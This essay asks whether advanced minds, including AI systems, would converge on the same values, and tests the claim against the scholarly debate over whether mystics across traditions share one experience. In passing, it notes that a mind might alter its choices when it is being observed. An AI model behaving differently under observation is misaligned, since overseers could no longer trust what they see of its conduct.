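# Will advanced minds converge on the same values? Testing the claim against the dispute over mystical experience

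## The claim about advanced minds and the older dispute that can test it

Some people who write about ethics and artificial intelligence expect any sufficiently advanced mind, whether human, alien or artificial, to arrive at the same values. They argue partly from existing agreement. Thoughtful people in very different societies condemn gratuitous cruelty, and people who reflect for long on a moral question often move closer together. Perhaps careful thought itself produces this agreement, in which case any mind capable of such thought would reach the same values, including kinds of mind nobody has met. Scholars of religion have argued for over a century about a similar inference. Mystics in many traditions seem to report the same insight, and some readers conclude that the mystics have all been in touch with one reality. In debating that conclusion, scholars have found many ways in which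 apparent agreement can mislead, and few of them are specific to religion.

### Versions of the convergence claim

The convergence claim is that sufficiently advanced minds with different starting points would come to hold the same values. If ten copies of one program give the same answer to a moral question, they have not converged, because they started out the same.

To "hold" a value can mean to believe in it or to care about it. A mind might believe that suffering is bad without caring enough to refrain from causing it. Metaethicists have long disagreed about whether a sincere moral judgement must bring some motivation with it. Anyone who hopes that convergence will make powerful AI safe needs agreement in motivation, and the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse include it in their term "WAM-convergence", which means convergence that is widespread, accurate and motivating.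 *The Superwisdom Thesis*, an essay arguing that superintelligence poses no existential threat, builds motivation into its definition of full intelligence, which is "the capacity to recognize objective value patterns and generate appropriate responses". By that definition, a machine that planned brilliantly but cared about nothing we value would not be superintelligent, but it would be just as dangerous.

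The claim also varies in how many minds it covers. The modest version concerns only reflective humans. A wider one includes any mind with a similar evolutionary past, such as an alien species that evolved in groups and had to cooperate to survive. The widest covers all advanced minds, whatever their origin. AI systems trained on human writing are hard to place among these versions, since they don't share our evolutionary past but learn from its products. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* limits its argument to such systems. It argues that superintelligence descended from language models will carry the deep structure of human values as part of what it is. The essay therefore rejects the orthogonality thesis (the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal) as a prediction about those systems, while granting that it "remains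 logically possible in the abstract". Even if the essay's prediction is right, it describes something closer to inheritance than to convergence, because the systems would have acquired their values from humans rather than reached them independently.

The convergence claim is about final values, which are the things a mind wants for their own sake. Instrumental convergence is the separate claim that minds with almost any final goal would want many of the same means, such as resources, knowledge and their own continued operation. Someone can accept it and still think that final goals vary without limit. Minds that value the same means may also fight over them, as two armies may fight over a bridge. Moral rules make it easy to confuse agreement on means with agreement on final values, because honesty and keeping promises help almost any group get what it wants. A rule found in every society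 might express a value its members share, or it might just be useful to people with different aims.

### The dispute over mystical reports

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mysticism* defines a mystical experience, roughly, as a purported awareness of realities or states of affairs that ordinary perception and introspection cannot reach, in which the usual division between the subject and the object of awareness fades or disappears. Examples include a sense of union with God, the realization that one is identical with Brahman (the sole reality in the Hindu school of Advaita Vedanta), and a Buddhist awareness of the world without any sense of separate things. Visions and voices do not count. People who have these experiences typically feel that they have learned something, which is why agreement among them came to matter. Philosophers such as C. D. Broad argued that if a person seems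 to perceive a thing, that is some reason to think the thing is there, and that the reason is stronger when people in other places, times and traditions seem to perceive it too. William James wrote of an "eternal unanimity" among mystics, but he also conceded that if one takes in the larger mass of mystical writing, "the supposed unanimity largely disappears".

Mystics contradict each other on the surface. One reports a personal God, another an impersonal Brahman, and a third no supersensory reality at all. To argue that they agree, one has to separate the experience, meaning what it was like, from its interpretation, meaning the significance or cause the mystic gives it. A physician with a headache feels what anyone else feels and then describes it in medical terms. Similarly, a Christian and an Advaitin might have the same experience and describe it in the terms of their own traditions.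 The philosopher Walter Stace and the psychologist Ralph Hood rely on this separation to defend the common core thesis, the view that mystical experiences in all cultures share the same basic features, whatever doctrines people attach to them. Constructivists, the best known being Steven Katz, reply that a mystic's language, beliefs and training shape the experience itself as well as the report, so there is no raw experience to separate from the interpretation. The dispute is hard to settle because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, scholars have only mystics' later accounts, and all sides agree that culture shapes those.

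Perennialism goes further than the common core thesis by holding that the mystical traditions share underlying doctrines about reality as well as a type of experience. Taylor explains in *A New Day for Perennialism* that traditionalist perennialists hold that all religions express one transcendent reality and derive their teachings from it. *Perennial Issues*, an essay that assesses perennialism against the Buddha's teachings, separates two perennialist claims: that the great traditions share a core of beliefs, and that this agreement proves the beliefs true. One can accept the first claim without accepting the second.

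The same distinction applies to the convergence claim, though this parallel has no source in either literature. Minds might all come to the same values without those values being correct in any deeper sense, and someone who denies that there are moral facts could still predict convergence. The two disputes also differ here. Broad wanted to argue from agreement among mystics to the existence of what they seemed to perceive, while believers in convergence primarily want to predict what other minds will value.

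The distinction between experience and interpretation has a rough counterpart in values. Suppose two people both say that lying is wrong, one because God forbids it and the other because lies do harm. They may share a value and explain it differently, or they may have two values that happen to overlap. We can find out by asking what each would do about a lie that harms nobody. We can't run that check on a mystic's inner experience, so the question is easier to answer for values, at least when we can observe a mind's choices and it does not change them because it is being observed.

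### How much an agreement is worth

A likelihood ratio is a way to measure what an observation is worth as evidence. It is how much more probable the observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is:

likelihood ratio = P(observation, if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(observation, if the rival is true)

Suppose a colleague says that the swimming pool is shut today. She would say so nine times in ten if it were shut, and one time in ten if it were open, having misread the sign. Her statement has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. If three equally reliable colleagues each walk past the pool, make mistakes independently, and all say it is shut, the ratio is 0.729 ÷ 0.001, or 729. But if two of them only repeat what the first one told them, the ratio is still 9.

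Multiplying the ratio by the odds one would have given beforehand gives the new odds. If the pool shuts on one day in a hundred, the odds beforehand are 1 to 99. Three separate witnesses raise the probability that it is shut to about 88 per cent, while one witness and two echoes raise it to only about 8 per cent. The listener hears the same three sentences in both cases, but the result depends on how likely those sentences were if the pool was open.

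The likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses, so its value for the convergence claim depends heavily on the rival chosen. Agreement among reflective humans is fairly probable if all advanced minds converge, and about as probable if only humans do, because humans share a biology and much of their history. The ratio between those two hypotheses is therefore close to 1, and further human agreement barely changes their relative odds. Such agreement can count against the view that humans do not converge at all, but that is a much weaker conclusion than people usually want to draw from it.

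### Alex Zhu's perennialism and AI

Alex Zhu, who publishes as Zhukeepa, has connected the two subjects directly. He won the US mathematical olympiad in 2012 and later turned to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. In the podcast interview *AI Alignment and the Distributed Second Coming of Christ*, he traces his interest in religion to a session with a bodyworker in which he seemed to become a baby again and let go of a grief from before his earliest memories. He concluded that the values people endorse may rest on emotional wounds they cannot remember. He found that people in spiritual traditions knew the experience, and that those he spoke to had "fairly convergent philosophical views". One of these views is that the true and the good are the same thing and seem to differ only because of distortions in our psychology. Another is that the self is neither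 the body nor the mind. He finds the convergence mainly among mystics and thinks mainstream religion has lost much of it.

Zhu states the link most boldly in Pace and Zhukeepa's *Extended Interview with Zhukeepa on Religion*, four conversations from April 2024 with Ben Pace, who works on the discussion forum LessWrong. Zhu holds that a solution to agent foundations would be equivalent to a technical formulation of the metaphysics on which, he believes, the mystical traditions of Judaism, Christianity, Islam, Buddhism and Hinduism converge. Agent foundations is the branch of alignment research that asks what an agent is, and how one should form beliefs and make decisions. He thinks that Christopher Langan, the author of a theory of everything called the Cognitive-Theoretic Model of the Universe, may already have found such a formulation. Zhu's belief that these traditions share a doctrine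 is perennialism in the full sense.

Zhu connects religion to agent foundations through software he would like to see, which would take in people's conflicting preferences and work out a synthesis that each could accept. No such synthesis would exist if some values were irreconcilable, so the software would need "universal laws for coordination", and Zhu takes these laws to be what religions are really about. This is a weak argument for convergence because it shows that his project needs such laws but gives no separate reason to believe they exist.

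Zhukeepa does give a reason in the podcast, where he rejects the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. He thinks a machine bent on turning the universe into paperclips would eventually see that it was confused about what mattered, although it might kill everyone first. He compares this to arithmetic, saying that no superintelligence could go on believing that 51 is prime. But any mind that can divide can check that 51 is 3 times 17, whatever that mind wants. The two sides disagree about whether a mistake about value can be checked in the same way.

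Pace presses Zhu on this in their third conversation, asking whether someone could "just terminally value hurting people", that is, want it for its own sake. Zhu calls such a being "anti-natural" and says it would be mistaken, but allows that it might stay mistaken for as long as it exists. This is a large concession because, although moral truth is compatible with a mind that can stay wrong forever, such a mind is a counterexample to the forecast that all minds will end up with the same values, unless only less capable minds can stay wrong in this way.

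Pace also thinks that the religious stories are flatly false, and that heaven and hell cannot be reconciled with reincarnation. Zhu answers that an electron also seemed unable to be both a particle and a wave until physicists had the right mathematics. Pace does not expect religious people to come up with "any good math", and so far Zhu has offered only the analogy, without equations. When Zhu lists what a Second Coming would bring, such as mass psychological healing and an end to factory farming, Pace replies that plenty of irreligious people could have written the list. In the pool example, the list corresponds to a report we would expect to hear whether or not the pool was shut.

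Zhu thinks prophecies about the end of the world are all basically the same. Pace replies that they look like a "standard attractor", a place where thinking tends to end up, and that this does not make them "truth-tracking". Zhu agrees, and adds that whether the prophecy comes true depends on what people do. Pace was speaking only of prophecies, but his point applies to any belief that recurs across cultures. A commenter on the interview offers one explanation for such recurrence: insights that religions share may have survived partly because they helped religions gain power.

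Another commenter objects that salvation through Christ alone is core Christian doctrine, and that Zhu's open-minded priests represent very few of their colleagues. Zhu says that such pluralists are uncommon, and describes them as people who think that what religions have in common matters more than what divides them. A sample of people who hold that view would report agreement even if the traditions as a whole were far apart.

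A later essay, Zhukeepa's *Secular interpretations of core perennialist claims*, is more guarded. He presents his readings of the shared doctrines as hypotheses and says he will not try to show there that the traditions contain them. One hypothesis is that whenever we resent reality for being as it is, we are protecting a blind spot. He finds this idea, "loosely speaking", in Christian forgiveness, Taoist non-resistance, Buddhist equanimity and Islamic submission to God. The looseness is a problem, because a great many teachings would match so general a description. He is unsure whether the hypothesis can hold for extreme suffering within standard science. He also discusses the claim that dying people always relive their lives in review, and writes that "my gut doesn't feel sold on it being true". A commenter on the essay goes further, noting that the study Zhukeepa cites found few such reviews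 among resuscitated patients, fewer than the commenter would have expected from survey bias and popular culture alone.

Other writing that brings contemplative traditions and AI together has different aims. *Why Buddhism and AI?*, for instance, opens with the Buddhist teacher Jack Kornfield asking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether AI could be built on the Bodhisattva vow to work for the liberation of all beings. Kornfield is proposing values to give a machine, which leaves open whether a machine would find them unaided. Zhu builds on the agreement among mystics. No published work appears to use the scholarly dispute over that agreement to test the claim about advanced minds, so any unattributed parallel between the two has to be judged on its own merits.

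## The case that mystics everywhere report the same thing

The argument usually starts from William James's Gifford Lectures XVI and XVII, published in 1902 in *The Varieties of Religious Experience*. James, who admitted that he had almost no mystical experience of his own, proposed four marks that separate mystical states from others. People who have had such a state say that words cannot convey it, which James called ineffability. It seems to them to be a state of knowledge as well as of feeling, which he called its "noetic quality". It is brief, seldom lasting more than an hour or two. While it lasts, they feel passive, as if their own will had stopped working or a higher power had taken hold of them. James thought the first two marks were enough to make a state mystical and the other two were only usually present.

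James used these marks to decide which experiences to call mystical, so their presence in every mystical report is not evidence that mystics agree. Similarly, a zoologist who defines birds as animals with feathers discovers nothing by finding that all birds have feathers, but would discover something by finding that they all lay eggs. Defenders of the common core thesis need to find shared features that nobody used to select the reports.

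James also noticed that a feeling of knowledge can have little content. When he inhaled nitrous oxide, the world's opposites seemed to melt into unity, and he could never quite dismiss the insight afterwards. Yet he observed that any words that survived such a revelation proved to be nonsense once the gas wore off. Two people can therefore both have an overwhelming sense of having learned something without having learned the same thing.

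Aldous Huxley claimed much more in *The Perennial Philosophy* (1945), an anthology of saints and sages with his own commentary. He found three teachings in them: that a divine reality underlies the world of things and minds, that something in the soul resembles this reality or is identical with it, and that the final purpose of human life is to know it. The third is a claim about values, so on his account mystics agree about what to live for as well as what exists. Huxley later wrote about taking mescaline and LSD. D'Angelo (2018), in *A Study of Perennial Philosophy and Psychedelic Experience*, calls him the most important figure in how postwar Americans understood such drugs. Reports from later drug users who had read him are therefore poor independent evidence for his view.

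Huxley's claim is about doctrine, and doctrines can contradict each other. A Christian who says that the soul unites with God but remains a creature and an Advaitin who says that the self simply is Brahman cannot both be right. Huxley has to show that they agree at a deeper level. Someone who defends only a shared experience can admit every doctrinal disagreement between the religions, but a shared experience settles much less than a shared doctrine would.

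### Stace's argument from the reports

Stace (1960), in *Mysticism and Philosophy*, defends the claim about experience. He concedes that nobody may ever have an experience free of all interpretation, but he thinks we can still distinguish experience from interpretation, and that interpretation comes in degrees. "I see red" adds very little to what we see, while the wave theory of colour adds a great deal. Likewise, a mystic's report of an undifferentiated unity is close to plain description, but a report of union with the Creator of the universe adds beliefs about where the world came from and in a personal God.

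Christian, Hindu and Buddhist mystics could disagree because their experiences differed, or because they explained the same experience using the different ideas they grew up with. We would expect their doctrines to differ in either case, so the difference is almost no evidence for one explanation over the other. Stace is therefore right to object to the argument of R. C. Zaehner, a Catholic scholar of Eastern religions, that the experiences must differ because the beliefs do.

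He looks instead at how mystics describe the experience when they interpret it least. He collects reports from Christians, Muslims, Jews, Hindus and Buddhists, and from people with no religious attachment, and sorts them into two types. In the extrovertive type, the senses stay open and the ordinary world appears as one. Ramakrishna, a nineteenth-century Hindu temple priest, perceived the altar, the door-sills and a cat as the goddess Kali, and gave the cat the food meant for the goddess's image. R. M. Bucke, riding home in a cab after an evening of poetry, saw for a few seconds that the universe was a living presence, not dead matter. In the introvertive type, sensations, images and thoughts disappear and only an empty unity remains. The Sufi poet Mahmud Shabistari wrote that there is no "I" or "you" in it, and that the seeker and the way become one.

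Stace lists seven features for each type. The extrovertive list begins with the vision that all things are one and the sense of an inner life or consciousness in them. The introvertive list begins with the empty unity and the absence of space and time. The other five features are the same on both lists:

- a sense that the experience is of something real
- blessedness, joy or peace
- a feeling of the holy or divine
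- paradox, as when grass and stone are different and yet identical
- the mystic's own statement that words cannot describe it

He regards the extrovertive type as an incomplete form of the introvertive, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as complete in its own right. His best evidence is the resemblance between the writings of the medieval Christians Eckhart and Ruysbroeck and the Upanishads, the ancient Hindu scriptures. The Christian and Hindu writers knew nothing of one another, yet he considers their descriptions of an undivided unity almost identical in wording.

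Many Christian and Muslim mystics insist that the soul stays distinct from God, which is a problem for this view. Stace suspects that they said so because they were nervous about their superiors. The medieval German friar Henry Suso writes that the spirit passes away into God, then adds that it does not do so completely, since it is still a created thing. Stace takes the first statement as a description of the experience and the second as an interpretation that the Church more or less dictated, though he allows that it may be sincere and even correct. A critic could just as easily say that Suso exaggerated and then corrected himself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, classical Christian mystics usually meant a loving union of wills rather than a literal merging, which supports the critic's reading.

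However, pressure from religious authorities makes some mystics' testimony more valuable, because a mystic who says something his teachers would punish is less likely to be repeating what they taught him. The Sufi al-Hallaj, for example, was executed in Baghdad in 922 after using language that seemed to claim identity with God.

Buddhism is harder to fit into Stace's account. The schools he calls Hinayana, of which Theravada survives today, teach that there is no self, while mystics elsewhere tend to say that the pure self remains once all content has gone. Stace answers that these mystics experience only the unity, that calling it a self is an interpretation, and that the Buddha declined to interpret it at all. This is ingenious and may be right, but Stace admits that he has no first-hand description of the Buddha's enlightenment, and he finds the trances recorded in the scriptures too formulaic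 to trust, so he relies mainly on doctrine. The scriptures call nirvana unborn, uncompounded and beyond understanding, and mystics elsewhere use similar terms. He infers from this that the experiences are similar too, although he had criticised Zaehner for treating differences in doctrine as evidence of different experiences.

Unity, the most important item on Stace's lists, is also partly a product of how he chose his cases. Margaret Montague, convalescing on a hospital porch one winter, suddenly saw every passer-by and sparrow as part of one ecstasy of joy, and was certain she had looked into the heart of reality. Stace classes this as a borderline case, chiefly because she did not feel that all things were one. If a report must include unity to count as typical, all the typical cases will include it.

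The other features don't have this problem, but one of Stace's examples does not fit them. He cites the English writer J. A. Symonds in support of the introvertive type. In the account that James quotes in the Gifford Lectures, Symonds lost space, time and sensation until nothing remained but "a pure, absolute, abstract Self". He disliked the trance, felt the sharpest doubt about reality while it lasted, and was thankful when it ended. Stace reasonably allows that a mystic may leave a feature out of a short account, but Symonds reported doubt and dread where Stace's list has reality and peace. His case is better evidence that mystics share a loss of content than that they share a mood.

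A defender of the convergence claim could treat moral disagreement much as Stace treats doctrine, though Stace does not draw the comparison. Suppose one society abandons its frail old people and another nurses them. The defender may say that both societies care about the old but only one has enough food. That could be true, and we could test it by seeing whether the first society nurses its old people after a good harvest. If the defender explains every disagreement this way and never tests the explanation, no disagreement could count against convergence.

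### Pure consciousness events

Robert Forman, a scholar of religion, bases the case on one kind of experience, the pure consciousness event, in which a person is reportedly awake and aware but has no thoughts, perceptions or sense of self. He argues that culture shapes an experience by supplying concepts, images and expectations. A pure consciousness event contains none of these, so culture has nothing to shape. If even one such event has occurred, then culture does not shape every mystical experience. And if people in several cultures have had them, their experiences were the same, because they contained nothing that could differ.

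Forman draws partly on texts. Eckhart describes a "forgetting" in which the soul lets go of concepts and sensations. The sixth-century Buddhist philosopher Paramartha held that concepts condition all our cognitions except the experience of emptiness. Forman also points out that beginners, including children, report such events even though they have had little time to absorb a mystical tradition.

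The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several reasons to doubt mystics' reports of empty experiences. Mystics may idealise: someone whose tradition prizes emptiness may remember a nearly empty experience as an empty one. They may also mean something else by words like "emptiness". In Jewish mysticism *ayin*, or nothingness, is full of divine reality, and a mystic may clear away ordinary thoughts to make room for it. Or the mystic may have had thoughts and sensations, hardly noticed them, and then forgotten them.

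The French psychologist Pierre Janet had evidence for something like this last possibility. He studied a mystic known as Madeleine at the Salpêtrière hospital in Paris. She believed she did not breathe during her ecstasies, but Janet counted twelve breaths a minute and found that she recognised objects he put in her hand. Stace replies that a sleepwalker steers round a table without being conscious of it, so Madeleine may have registered the objects without any conscious sensation. He adds that a faint leftover image would hardly matter, since nobody would mistake a dim spot of light for God or nirvana. Forman can use the first reply but not the second, because his argument requires that nothing at all is left for culture to shape, while Stace needs only very similar experiences.

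It is also unclear how people could know they had been in such a state. If it contained nothing, they would have nothing to remember, and dreamless sleep leaves the same kind of gap between before and after. Defenders answer that a person can recall, immediately afterwards, an awareness they were not attending to at the time. Some add that coming out of the state may reliably produce a true belief that it happened, and that this is enough for knowledge even if the person can't cite evidence.

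Even so, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that some content must remain, such as a sense of simplicity or of profound significance, or the event would be mere unconsciousness. Forman has a serious problem either way. If the event is completely empty, people's experiences of it match only in lacking content. If it contains a sense of profound significance, a constructivist can ask whether the person's training put it there.

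Pure consciousness events may also matter little to some of the traditions themselves. Yaroslav Komarovski, who studies Tibetan Buddhism, argues that the realisation of emptiness in its Madhyamaka philosophy is not such an event. In his view, the realisation arises from specifically Buddhist techniques and changes a person in specifically Buddhist ways, and a pure consciousness event would be at best a minor episode on the path. Lola Williamson interviewed practitioners of Transcendental Meditation and found that their experiences of transcendence varied and were not empty of content. Forman can accept Komarovski's point and keep his counterexample to constructivism, because even an unimportant pure consciousness event would be a counterexample. But he can't then present the pure consciousness event as the core of every mystical tradition.

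### Hood's questionnaire and the factor studies

Ralph Hood published his Mysticism Scale in 1975 to test the common core thesis on living people. Its 32 statements are based on Stace's features, except paradox, and respondents say how well each one describes an experience they have had. Half of the statements are worded negatively, so that someone who agrees with everything will not score as a mystic. Critics object that a scale written from the common core thesis assumes what it tests. Hood nevertheless thinks studies using the scale give the thesis "strong empirical support".

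Much of that support comes from confirmatory factor analysis. Researchers propose that a few underlying dimensions, called factors, account for the answers, and they specify which statements belong to which factor. This model predicts which answers should rise and fall together, and the researchers measure how far the real answers depart from the prediction. If the model fits, people who accept one introvertive statement tend to accept the others. A good fit in two countries means that answers group together in the same way in both, but the experiences behind them may still differ. For example, Norway and Kenya have very different climates, but in both countries people who report heavy rain might also report floods, and those who report heat might also report drought.

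*Dimensions of the Mysticism Scale* (Hood, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2001) tested a model with three factors: introvertive experience, extrovertive experience and interpretation. The model fit data from a mostly Christian sample of 1,379 Americans, then from a second group of 188 Americans and a group of 185 Iranian Muslims. The links between each type of experience and interpretation were almost identical in the two countries, but the two types of experience were more closely linked among the Americans.

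Some of the results fit Stace less well. Statements about ineffability belonged with introvertive experience at least as much as with interpretation, as Hood had predicted. In both countries, people who scored higher on the introvertive factor tended to have more psychological dysfunction, which is closer to Symonds's dread than to blessedness and peace. Higher scores on interpretation were associated with better mental health only among the Iranians. How people interpret a mystical experience may therefore affect them differently in different cultures, even where their answers have the same structure.

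In 2011 Zhuo Chen, Hood and colleagues studied 139 Chinese Buddhist monks and nuns and found that the unity a mystic finds within and the unity a mystic sees in the world did not form separate factors. This is compatible with the view that unity is the core of mystical experience, since Stace himself regarded the two types as species of one genus. But it does suggest that his division between them is not universal. Given this result and the weaker link among the Iranians, the relation between the two types seems to be the part of his scheme that varies most with culture.

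The same group also gave the scale to Tibetan Buddhists, and defenders of a common core, including Taylor, cite that study as support. But it does not resolve Komarovski's objection, because Tibetan Buddhists might respond to the statements in the expected pattern even if their own teachers would say none of the statements describes the realisation of emptiness.

Alex Gamma and Thomas Metzinger asked about pure awareness in much finer detail in a 92-item online survey of meditators, published in 2021, which drew 1,403 usable responses. They settled on twelve factors, which together explained 44 per cent of the variation in the answers. One factor covered peace, bliss and silence, another luminosity, and another thoughts and feelings. An experience with no content should not need twelve dimensions to describe it, so the survey is evidence against taking "pure" literally, unless the respondents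 were using one name for several different states. Most respondents answered in German or English, and vipassana and Zen were the most common practices, so the survey provides a good deal of evidence about modern meditators but little about whether separate traditions agree.

### Recent defences

The recent chapter by Hood and Clark, in *The Uncommonness of the Common Core*, relies less on questionnaires to make the case. They trace the separation of experience from interpretation through James and Stace, and illustrate it with Teresa of Avila, a sixteenth-century Spanish nun. They see a tension in her writings between her experience and the theology she used to explain it. They also discuss critics such as McGinn and Wulff, who doubt that a scale can measure mysticism adequately. In response, they propose combining psychology with philosophy and theology, and no longer reducing transcendent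 experience to illness or a product of culture. This would add evidence that no questionnaire can collect, but it would also bring back the differences that Stace tried to set aside, because theologians of different faiths disagree about what mystics encounter.

Taylor proposes a "soft" perennialism, which gives up the claim that all religions teach the same thing and relies instead on what people experience. His strongest evidence comes from people outside any tradition. If training produces mystical experience, people without training should not have it, or should have something different. Taylor and a colleague analysed 91 reports of what they call awakening experiences, most of which happened outside any spiritual tradition. The reports described joy, heightened perception and a sense of oneness, much as mystics do. Psychological turmoil was the most common trigger, at about 40 per cent,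 followed by contact with nature at 25 per cent. One man from a non-religious family remembered running out to play when he was about six and seeing a telegraph pole, the road and himself all pulsate with life.

These cases are a real difficulty for the view that a religious tradition supplies the whole content of a mystical experience, but they are weaker evidence that culture supplies none of it. Spiritual practice was a trigger in 23.5 per cent of the reports and spiritual reading in 16.5 per cent, so a fair number of these people had met mystical ideas. Others may have met them without noticing. Stace says that mystical ideas have passed into general literature, where sensitive readers can pick them up. His example is Wordsworth, whose lines on a spirit that "rolls through all things" sound mystical although he probably never had a full mystical experience. The man who saw the telegraph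 pole was also an adult when he described the experience. Taylor replies that people remember so unusual an event vividly and may find the words for it only later. That is plausible, but those words will come from the culture they know as adults.

Taylor, too, moves from experience back to doctrine. He infers from the reports that an all-pervading spiritual force exists, and that Brahman, the Dao and the Jewish mystics' En Sof are different conceptions of it. He concedes that Theravada Buddhism has no such force and that Brahman is static while the Dao is dynamic, so he faces the same kind of disagreement that led him to prefer experience to doctrine.

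## The case that each tradition produces its own experience

Stace and Forman both look for a part of mystical experience that does not come from culture. The philosopher Steven Katz argued in a 1978 chapter, "Language, Epistemology, and Mysticism", that no such part exists. In *The mystical is culturally relative*, a later restatement for general readers, he objects that defenders of a common core start too late, with the experience itself and the words mystics later use to describe it. Before having any mystical experience, a mystic already belongs to a religion, knows its scriptures, and has almost always had a teacher from it.

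The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his argument as two premises and a conclusion:

1. A mystic's concepts completely determine the nature and content of the mystical experience.
2. Mystics from different traditions have pervasively different concepts.
3. Therefore, no experience is common to the traditions.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because different causes can have the same effect. A gas boiler and a wood stove can both heat a room to 20 degrees. Katz also needs to show that the concepts on which the traditions differ affect the experience. Forman (1988), in *The Construction of Mystical Experience*, reports a related complaint by the philosopher Anthony Perovich that Katz never specifies which concepts take part, so his account leaves open that changing one's mind about some half-forgotten fact would change the experience too. Katz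 does not discuss advanced minds, but anyone who argued that minds with different origins must end up with different values would likewise need to show that the differences in origin affect those values.

### Devekut, Advaita and nirvana

Katz uses religious texts to show how much the traditions' concepts differ. Jewish mystics usually seek to cling to God, which is called *devekut* in Hebrew. Katz argues that they learn from childhood that God and human beings are distinct, so they experience God as someone else, however close they come, and rarely if ever lose themselves in the encounter.

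In Advaita Vedanta, the mystic has no separate God to cling to. A person's essence already is Brahman, so the mystic discovers an identity that was there all along. Shankara, the school's leading eighth-century philosopher, rejected the common image of a drop of water merging into a jar of water, which implies that there were once two things. He preferred to say that the whole sun appears in every ripple on a pond.

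Nirvana involves no God to cling to and no self that could turn out to be Brahman. Buddhists understand it as release from craving and suffering, and Katz concludes that it is not a relation between the mystic and anything else. The phrase "union with the absolute" does not accurately describe any of the three goals.

This is good evidence that the traditions aim at different things, but much weaker evidence that their mystics have different experiences. Most of it is doctrine, and as Stace objected to Zaehner, doctrines can differ even when experiences are the same. Katz can infer different experiences from different doctrines only by assuming that concepts determine experience.

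Some Jewish mystics also wrote things that Katz's account would not lead us to expect. Isaac of Acre, a Kabbalist active around 1300, described the soul's absorption into God "as a jug of water into a running well". The Hasidic master Shneur Zalman of Liadi compared a person to a drop in the ocean of the Infinite, whose separateness is an illusion. Scholars disagree about whether such passages claim real identity with God or exaggerate a close communion. Moshe Idel, a historian of Jewish mysticism, thinks devekut's central place in the tradition matters more than whether we define it as union or communion. Katz's example, however, works only if devekut keeps the mystic and God apart. He could reply that Judaism is a large tradition and gave Isaac other concepts to draw on. But if it contains concepts of both communion and absorption, we can no longer predict which experience a mystic will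 have just from knowing that the mystic is Jewish.

Katz has another argument that does not depend on how far concepts shape experience. Mystics in many traditions call their experiences ineffable or paradoxical, and Stace counts both among the shared features. According to Knepper (2001), in *Katz (ed.), Mysticism and Philosophical Analysis*, Katz replies that these words give us nothing to compare. If one traveller returns from Iceland and another from Peru, and neither can describe what they saw, we have no reason to think they saw the same thing. Katz also considers lists of shared features too general to tell us what the experience is. He is right about ineffability and paradox, but Stace's empty unity is more specific, since it excludes any experience in which someone saw a colour or had a thought. Katz does not discuss moral agreement, but the same caution applies there, since two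 societies may both condemn unjust killing and disagree in nearly every case about whether a killing is unjust.

### Strong and moderate constructivism

Katz's chapter rests on what he calls a "single epistemological assumption", that there are no pure, unmediated experiences. In *Mystical experience across cultures* (2022), a post on the blog Love of All Wisdom, Amod Lele objects that so strong a claim should be a conclusion, not an assumption, and that Katz defines neither "mediated" nor "unmediated". Lele offers newborn infants as a possible counterexample, since they have not yet encountered language. However, infants would show only that people can have unmediated experiences before they acquire concepts, whereas an adult mystic would have to return to that state after acquiring them.

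The assumption draws partly on Immanuel Kant, who argued that the mind supplies space, time and causality to everything we experience. But Kant thought that every human mind supplies the same ones, which would tend to make people's experiences alike. To explain why experiences differ between traditions, Katz has to add that minds also supply Jewish or Buddhist concepts, and that nobody can set these aside. *Hyperkantianism in recent discussions of mystical experience* calls this position "hyper-Kantian".

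Katz illustrates this with Manet, who knew that Notre Dame was a Gothic cathedral and so painted pointed arches where the building has round ones. Katz concludes that Manet's belief shaped what he saw. Perhaps it did, but Manet may have seen round arches and painted pointed ones out of habit. Even if Katz is right, the belief changed only the shape of some arches, and Manet would still have seen a large building without it.

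This example fits moderate constructivism, which holds that a culture's concepts shape every part of every mystical experience, but that the experience also contributes something of its own. Strong constructivism holds that culture completely determines whatever the experience seems to reveal. Robert Gimello, who contributed to one of Katz's collections, took the strong view, calling mystical experiences "simply the psychosomatic enhancement of religious beliefs and values".

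Katz moves between a strong and a moderate version of constructivism. He says that a mystic's surroundings "over-determine" the experience, but Forman finds that Katz more often says that concepts "shape" and "color" it, and Knepper notes that Katz briefly allows a role for whatever the mystic encounters. Only the strong version supports his conclusion that there can be no common experience. Culture might affect every part of two mystics' experiences and still leave them alike in important respects, just as a French speaker and a Japanese speaker can say the same English sentence in different accents. Moderate constructivism is far easier to believe, but someone who accepts it can also accept much of the common core thesis.

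### Zaehner's three types

R. C. Zaehner had already argued in 1957 that mystics have three different types of experience. In the "panenhenic" type, a person experiences themselves and all of nature as one. In the monistic type, they experience an undifferentiated unity beyond space and time. In the theistic type, the mystic and God remain distinct. In his view, a Christian and a Hindu could have the same type of experience, so he disagrees with Katz as well as with Stace.

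Zaehner, a Catholic, ranked theistic experience above monistic experience, which he thought expressed a self-centred wish to be part of the ultimate. Advaitins reverse the ranking and regard theistic experiences as those of a mind not yet free of illusion. This disagreement seems hard to settle, since each side judges the other's experiences by its own doctrine.

Buddhist experiences also fit Zaehner's scheme poorly. He classed them as monistic, although Buddhists explicitly reject that description, and he later admitted that Zen experiences fit none of his types. He could have added a fourth type, and a theory with four types would still be more informative than one with a separate type for every tradition. But if he had to add another type whenever a tradition failed to fit, he would end up close to Katz's position.

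### Surprised mystics and heretics

If expectations create mystical experiences, people who expect nothing should not have them, and trained mystics should experience roughly what they expect. Forman offers counterexamples to both predictions. Among the untrained he lists St Paul on the road to Damascus, R. M. Bucke in his cab, Bernadette Roberts, who wrote *The Experience of No-Self*, and a 28-year-old man who told him about a wholly unanticipated experience he had at 15. Bucke and Roberts did not turn to religious texts to understand what had happened until months or years later.

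Forman anticipates the reply that such people pick up religious ideas from their surroundings, which he calls "prefigurement by osmosis". He finds it somewhat plausible but ad hoc. The reply is more plausible in some of his cases than he allows. Bucke had spent the evening on poetry, and Stace noted that mystical ideas reach people through poetry even if they never read a mystic. Roberts had religious training as a Carmelite nun, even if convent life had not led her to expect losing her sense of self. The man's experience at 15 is better evidence for Forman's view, but Forman heard about it some thirteen years later.

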